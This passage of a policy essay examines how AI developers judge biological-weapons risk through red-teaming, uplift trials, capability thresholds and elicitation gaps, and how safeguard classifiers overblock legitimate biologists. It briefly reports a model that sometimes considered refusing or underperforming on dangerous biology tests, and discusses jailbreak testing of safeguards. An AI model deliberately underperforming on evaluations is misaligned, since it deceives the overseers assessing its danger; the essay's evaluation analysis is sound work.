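If none of 30 sessions succeeds, the testers can be 95% confident that sessions of this kind succeed less than about 10% of the time. That is a loose limit for such a serious harm. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 74% chance that all 30 sessions failed, but an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 sessions without a success.

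The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they rarely are. If three experts hold ten sessions each and each expert keeps to a favourite approach, the exercise may be closer to three observations than to 30. If all three observations are failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Testers can also fail to recognise a success. If they overlook half of the dangerous answers, a 10% limit on the rate of recognised successes implies a limit of nearly 20% on the rate of all successes.

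More sessions of the same kind would solve some of these problems, but the upper limit they produced would apply only to attempts like the ones the testers made, not to an adversary who does something else. If an approach works 80% of the time but none of the testers thought of it, they could hold 3,000 sessions without learning that it exists. A null result from an uplift trial has the same limitation, but a red-team exercise usually involves fewer people, so its null result is weaker still.

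### The case for red-teaming

Despite these faults, red-teaming has advantages over a trial, including speed. The organisers of the Active Site trial needed more than a year, but a few experts can examine a new checkpoint in days, while the developer still has time to change it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that outside testers have been particularly valuable when a model's abilities improve sharply or people can interact with it in a new way. Existing tests may not cover the new ability. For example, OpenAI asked scientists to examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

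Red-teamers can change direction as they work, so they also find things that nobody planned to measure. A trial's designers must choose the task and the outcome in advance, and if they choose badly, the trial will miss the danger however many people take part. Red-teamers can discover which tasks are worth a trial. OpenAI similarly uses their qualitative findings to build automated evaluations that it can rerun on later models.

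A single verified success is also enough to set a floor. If testers treat 30 sessions as a random sample, one success gives a 95% lower limit of only about 0.2% on the success rate. But if they recorded how they got the answer, they can repeat the same steps in fresh sessions. If 18 of 20 repeats succeed, the lower limit for that approach is 72%. Testers chose the approach before running the new sessions, so luck in the original search does not inflate the figure. The 72% is a valid floor on what anyone with the testers' skill, time and access could get from the model.

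Results are harder to verify in biology than in cybersecurity, where a tester can run an attack in a simulated system and see whether it works. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* quotes Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, as saying "You can't test biology end to end". Testers cannot let a participant build a weapon, but they can compare an answer with a method that experts know to be correct, or try a harmless step in a laboratory. These checks set a floor only for the part they cover. An expert's opinion that a whole plan is convincing does not set a floor on its success, for the same reason that a high mark in a planning trial does not.

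### Repetition, controls and outside access

Developers already repeat some of their red-teaming. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards against jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds, to see whether old weaknesses had returned, and ran new rounds of automated attacks to look for new ones. In May 2025, UK AISI began a continuing programme of testing OpenAI's safeguards that is not tied to a particular launch, so its testers can build on what they learned from the last product. Repeating a capability test in the same way, with a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt, would show whether a new checkpoint had become more dangerous.

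A red-team exercise can include a comparison without becoming a large trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people without the model, the model alone, and the two together. A developer could do this on a small scale by giving some red-teamers only a search engine and running the model alone on the same tasks. Testers who know they have the newest model may expect more from it and try harder, so the developer could also hide which model they are using, as Reflection did with aliases when it compared two models.

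With so few people, many of these comparisons would produce null results, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a better way to report them. Researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter for policy, then test whether the data rule it out, a method known as equivalence testing. If RAND had chosen one point on its viability scale as the smallest worrying improvement, it could have reported that its data were inconsistent with an average benefit of that size. This would have been more informative than "no significant difference" and harder to mistake for proof that the models gave no help.

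The largest developers already use outside testers. The Irish Times names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio among the specialists that AI companies use. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists expert red-teaming, red-teaming with CAISI and uplift trials as separate parts of its biological evaluation. These methods are useful together because each can check the others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an emerging view, from red-teaming Opus 4.6, that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but cannot produce truly novel insights. That it multiplies a researcher's efforts is a claim about uplift, which a trial with a control arm can test.

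A red-team exercise run by outside experts is not independent if the developer chooses the checkpoint, sets the time limit and decides what the experts may publish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government institutes could keep a secure register for uplift studies, where researchers would record their plans and submit their methods for review before collecting data. The same arrangement would suit red-team exercises. Reviewers with access to the register could confirm which model the experts tested, how many sessions they held and how many failed, without publishing transcripts.

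## Can an uplift trial justify releasing a model?

An uplift trial can be enough to show that a model needs strong protections, but almost never that they are unnecessary. If a valid lower bound is above the developer's capability threshold, the model's true capability is too, and better elicitation could only widen the gap. If the lower bound is below the threshold, the true capability may be on either side. To clear the model, the developer needs an upper bound below the threshold, which the trials run so far have not provided.

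Developers can also justify a release by accepting that a model may be dangerous and arguing that its safeguards keep the risk low. A trial contributes little to this argument because participants often use a helpful-only version of the model, and those results don't show how well the safeguards work. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that when it already has the protections needed to keep risk low, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer.

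### Protections as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. It explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg). The evidence in its system card included the acquisition-planning trials. Their results were imprecise but made it harder to argue that the model was harmless.

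Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own. It treated the product as "High" in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The decision therefore did not depend on a trial showing that it could.

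These decisions reverse the burden of proof. The developer adds protections whenever it cannot rule out a danger, rather than only when a test reveals one, so weak evidence leads to protections instead of a release without them. Once the protections are in place, a positive trial result changes little, and only a negative result could justify removing them. Trials are least suited to clearing a model, which is how the developer would then be using them.

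### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

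Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. It cites signs that the model provides specific, actionable information that would save even experts a lot of time. Human trials played only a small part in this judgement. Anthropic counted its biological uplift trial as evidence about new weapons, and relied on automated tests and expert red-teaming for known weapons. It reports no trial designed around the people CB-1 describes, such as science graduates without a doctorate. The judgement is still reasonable as a precaution, since a null result from such a trial would not have shown that the model falls below the threshold.

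Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because CB-2 is about replacing a specialist. A model that doubled an expert team's speed would give it substantial uplift without replacing anyone on it. An ordinary uplift trial therefore doesn't measure the capability CB-2 describes. A more direct test would compare teams that have the model but no specialist with teams that have a specialist but no model.

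Anthropic's tabletop exercise on a hypothetical crop disease came closest to this, although its specialist teams also had the model. Anthropic regarded the exercise as the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. Each two-person team finished in 16 hours. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average, which makes the teams about 36 times as fast. That speedup depends on the graders' estimate because the exercise had no control arm to measure how long the work takes without AI.

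The biological uplift trial suggested the opposite, because every team's plan had critical gaps. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's thresholds, reports that a similar failure supported the earlier judgement on Claude Mythos Preview. But both trials had few participants. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and ten out of ten with a rate of up to 26%.

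Flaws in a test also matter more when a developer uses it to justify releasing a model. Participants in the Mythos 5 trial used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also noticed that it sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, though the company thought the effect on its conclusions was insignificant. Either problem could be part of the reason the teams failed, whereas neither would have cast much doubt on the result if they had succeeded.

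Anthropic did not treat its verdict as permission to release the model without further protections. It thought Mythos 5 might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added new biology classifiers to the public version, Claude Fable 5, and planned to offer the full biological capabilities only to vetted users. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. It also acknowledged that a determined and sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

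For less capable models, Anthropic relies on comparison with stronger ones. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and noted in the model's card that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5. It also judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by its larger models. Comparison gives something like an upper bound with little effort. If one model is below a threshold and another is no better at anything relevant, the second is below it too. This works only if the general ranking also holds for biology and the verdict on the stronger model was right. For Opus 5, the stronger model was Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, the model Anthropic had found hardest to judge.

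In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In its outside review, MCNAIR agreed with this judgment based on the public evidence, but noted that the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

MCNAIR also suspected that Anthropic had not got the model's best performance in one automated design test. The model was allowed a million tokens, worth about $50, while the people it was compared with had two to three hours of specialist time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. On those figures, the labour cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger token allowance might have raised the model's score.

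Yes-or-no thresholds add to the difficulty. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that the difficulty of measuring these capabilities biases verdicts towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. A level for models that greatly speed up expert teams would have described Mythos 5 better than "not CB-2" did. Anthropic's February 2026 policy moves some way in this direction. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, the policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk.

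### A worked decision

Suppose a policy requires strong protections for any model that at least triples novices' success rate, and a trial estimates a risk ratio of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. The whole interval is below 3, so the trial does not establish that the model needs protections, and a developer who took the trial at face value would release the model without them.

But the interval accounts only for chance, and better elicitation might also raise the ratio. If the developer believes that practised users with good tools would succeed twice as often as the participants did, the upper end becomes 2.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the model fails.

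| Assumed elicitation gap | Best estimate × gap | Upper end × gap | Verdict using the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.6 | Pass |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 | Fail |
| Factor of 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | Fail |
| Factor of 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Fail |

With a gap of two, the model would still pass if the developer doubled only the best estimate. Using the upper end makes more sense when the aim is to rule out a danger. The model then passes only if the gap is smaller than 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15.

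Multiplying the ratio by the margin works only when success is fairly rare. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 14% with it, doubling the second figure gives 28% and a ratio of 2.8. If the rates are 40% and 56%, doubling gives an impossible 112%. With a 40% baseline, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, so no model, however dangerous, would reach the threshold. Applying the margin to the success rate with the model and then recalculating the ratio is safer.

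A larger trial would be an expensive way to solve the problem. To pass with a margin of two, the upper end of the interval would have to be below 1.5. If the best estimate stayed at 1.4, the distance from the estimate to the upper end, measured on a logarithmic scale, would have to shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{\ln(2.6/1.4)}{\ln(1.5/1.4)} = \frac{0.619}{0.069} \approx 9$$

Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the developer would need about 80 times as many participants, or more than 12,000 people for a trial the size of Active Site's. Evidence that the elicitation gap was small would be much more useful than a larger sample.

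The factor of two is a judgement. The studies that compared assisted people with standalone models found gaps ranging from nothing to almost threefold, and they used other tasks and models. How cautious the developer should be also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If failing to protect against a real danger is 50 times as bad as adding needless protections, the developer should add protections whenever the model has more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being over the threshold.

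Treating the trial's interval as a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of this probability. The probability that the ratio is above 3 is then about 1% with no margin and 42% with a margin of two. The same trial therefore supports opposite decisions depending on the assumed margin, which the trial did not test.

### What would bring a trial closer to an upper bound?

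A trial comes closer to an upper bound as it tests more ways to get more from the model. Each added way addresses a different reason for a low result.

| Change | Shortfall that it reduces |
|---|---|
| Use a helpful-only model | Refusals |
| Recruit experts and practised AI users | Poor questions, and errors that users miss |
| Provide agents and specialist software | Work that a chat window leaves to the user |
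| Train the model further on the task | Ability that prompting does not bring out |
| Allow months instead of hours or weeks | Too little time to learn and try again |
| Test the standalone model on the same task | Users who make the model's answers worse |
| Retest on a schedule | Techniques that people discover after the release |

Expert participants are especially useful when a threshold concerns novices. An expert with a model should do at least as well as a novice with the same model, so the experts' success rate is a rough ceiling on the novices'. If none of 60 experts with the best available tools completed a task, their true success rate would probably be below 5%, and the novices' rate should be lower still. The ceiling applies to success rates but not to uplift, because experts also do better without the model.

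Developers can also check whether extra elicitation is still improving the results. Suppose that 20% of participants succeed with a basic chat window, 28% after training, 31% with better tools and 32% when an expert writes their prompts. The results are levelling off, which is some evidence that the maximum is not much higher, although a very different technique might still work much better. If the figures were 20%, 28%, 39% and 52%, the developer would have no reason to expect the next improvement to be small. MCNAIR recommends a similar check for automated tests, asking Anthropic to report how the score changes as the model gets more computing power.

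Some of the shortfall will remain whatever the developer does. Ho and Berg point out that real attackers may have more time, motivation and grit than participants, and bonuses can only partly make up for that. Safety concerns also often rule out the realistic trials that would give the strongest evidence that a model is safe to release. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Steph Guerra of RAND said that a study to show that AI can help someone build a virus is often neither possible nor advisable.

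### Are trials too slow to decide releases?

Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to the essay that one of the Active Site trial's organisers wrote for METR. That trial lasted eight weeks, after long preparation. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in the Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished that a jump in a model's cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

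According to the METR essay, the main obstacle to running uplift trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations. Money is a smaller problem. The essay compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but most benchmarks stop being informative within months, once models outscore the experts. A judgement about CB-2 most needs trials with teams of experts, but according to the essay these will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

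The essay proposes that researchers run a large trial with several models perhaps twice a year, rather than tying trials to individual releases, and use the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. Ho and Berg had suggested similar intervals. This would help, but results could still arrive long after a model's release. Suppose trials start every January and July, last eight weeks and take six months to analyse and publish. A model that just missed the January trial would join the July one, and its results would appear almost 14 months after its release. Running four trials a year would shorten the wait to about 11 months. Cutting analysis and publication to one month instead would shorten it to under nine.

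METR's essay limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse by tightening the safeguards later. It argues that a few months of higher risk from such a release may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a developer can't take back advice an attacker has already received.

Developers of open-weight models can't restrict them after release, so a trial must finish beforehand to affect the decision. Yet Reflection's trial of Beam gave 20 people only five hours each. Delaying release by a few months to run a larger trial would be easier to defend for an open-weight model than for one its developer can still restrict.

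A developer can fit a trial around a release in several ways. It can begin testing an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and check later that the final model is no stronger. It can give the model to a small group of trusted users first and complete the trial before opening access to everyone. It can also build the safeguards in advance, which the METR essay argues developers should do anyway because recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started building safeguards only after a trial had found a danger would have to delay the release or go without protection in the meantime.

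### The cost of needless protections

Protecting every model that might be dangerous also has drawbacks, which fall mostly on legitimate biologists. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a biology or chemistry request, the app passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's API blocks it by default. The Irish Times reported that Fable 5 fell back to the older model for "most requests related to biology and chemistry", and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

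Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which partly explains the early overblocking. In August 2026 it updated the classifiers, which cut wrongly blocked requests by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. In September it began giving vetted life scientists more access.

False blocks can far outnumber correct ones because so few biologists mean harm. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks nearly all of these and 20% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block about ten dangerous ones and 200,000 legitimate ones. Cutting false blocks by 85% would still leave 30,000, some of which would affect people working on vaccines and treatments.

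The burden of the protections is harder to justify when the evidence for them is only loosely related to the danger. A high benchmark score shows that a model knows a lot of biology, which is also what makes it useful to researchers. In its trial, Amazon would have flagged all four domains if it had looked only at the instructions the model gave. Comparing the trial's arms led it to flag only one. This didn't show that the other three were safe, but it helped Amazon decide where to concentrate its efforts.

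Trials may be more useful for deciding where to put protections than for deciding whether a model needs any. If a trial shows that a model helps novices mainly at certain steps, the developer can build narrower classifiers for those steps and let the model answer other biology questions. The developer would still need some protection elsewhere, since the participants may have missed other ways of using the model.

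### Attempts to improve the evidence

STREAM (ChemBio), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to let outsiders judge whether a test supports the developer's conclusion. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers. The standard covers what a test measured, how testers ran it and how the result affected the developer's decision. In the worked example, a report with that information would show whether the developer had allowed for an elicitation gap and how large a gap it had assumed. Readers could then dispute the factor of two instead of guessing at it. However, STREAM focuses on benchmarks, and better reporting cannot make a small trial more precise.

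In October 2026 the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) puts public funding at £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely in computing power and credits for using their models. According to Hindustan Times, one of the Lab's objectives is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But The St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the government's announcement, *Great Britain*, describes the Lab's initial work as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. That work could reduce the harm from an attack, but it won't show what a model can be made to do. If the Lab later tested models, its reliance on support from two of the companies that make them would be a problem, even though it will be an independent non-profit.

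The same package gives UK AISI another £120 million to do research, test new systems and develop technical standards, which is more directly relevant to uplift trials. UK AISI already runs studies with novices. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. If a trial found a similar ratio for a task covered by the invented policy, and the lower end of its interval was above 3, the developer would have to add protections even if it knew nothing about the elicitation gap.
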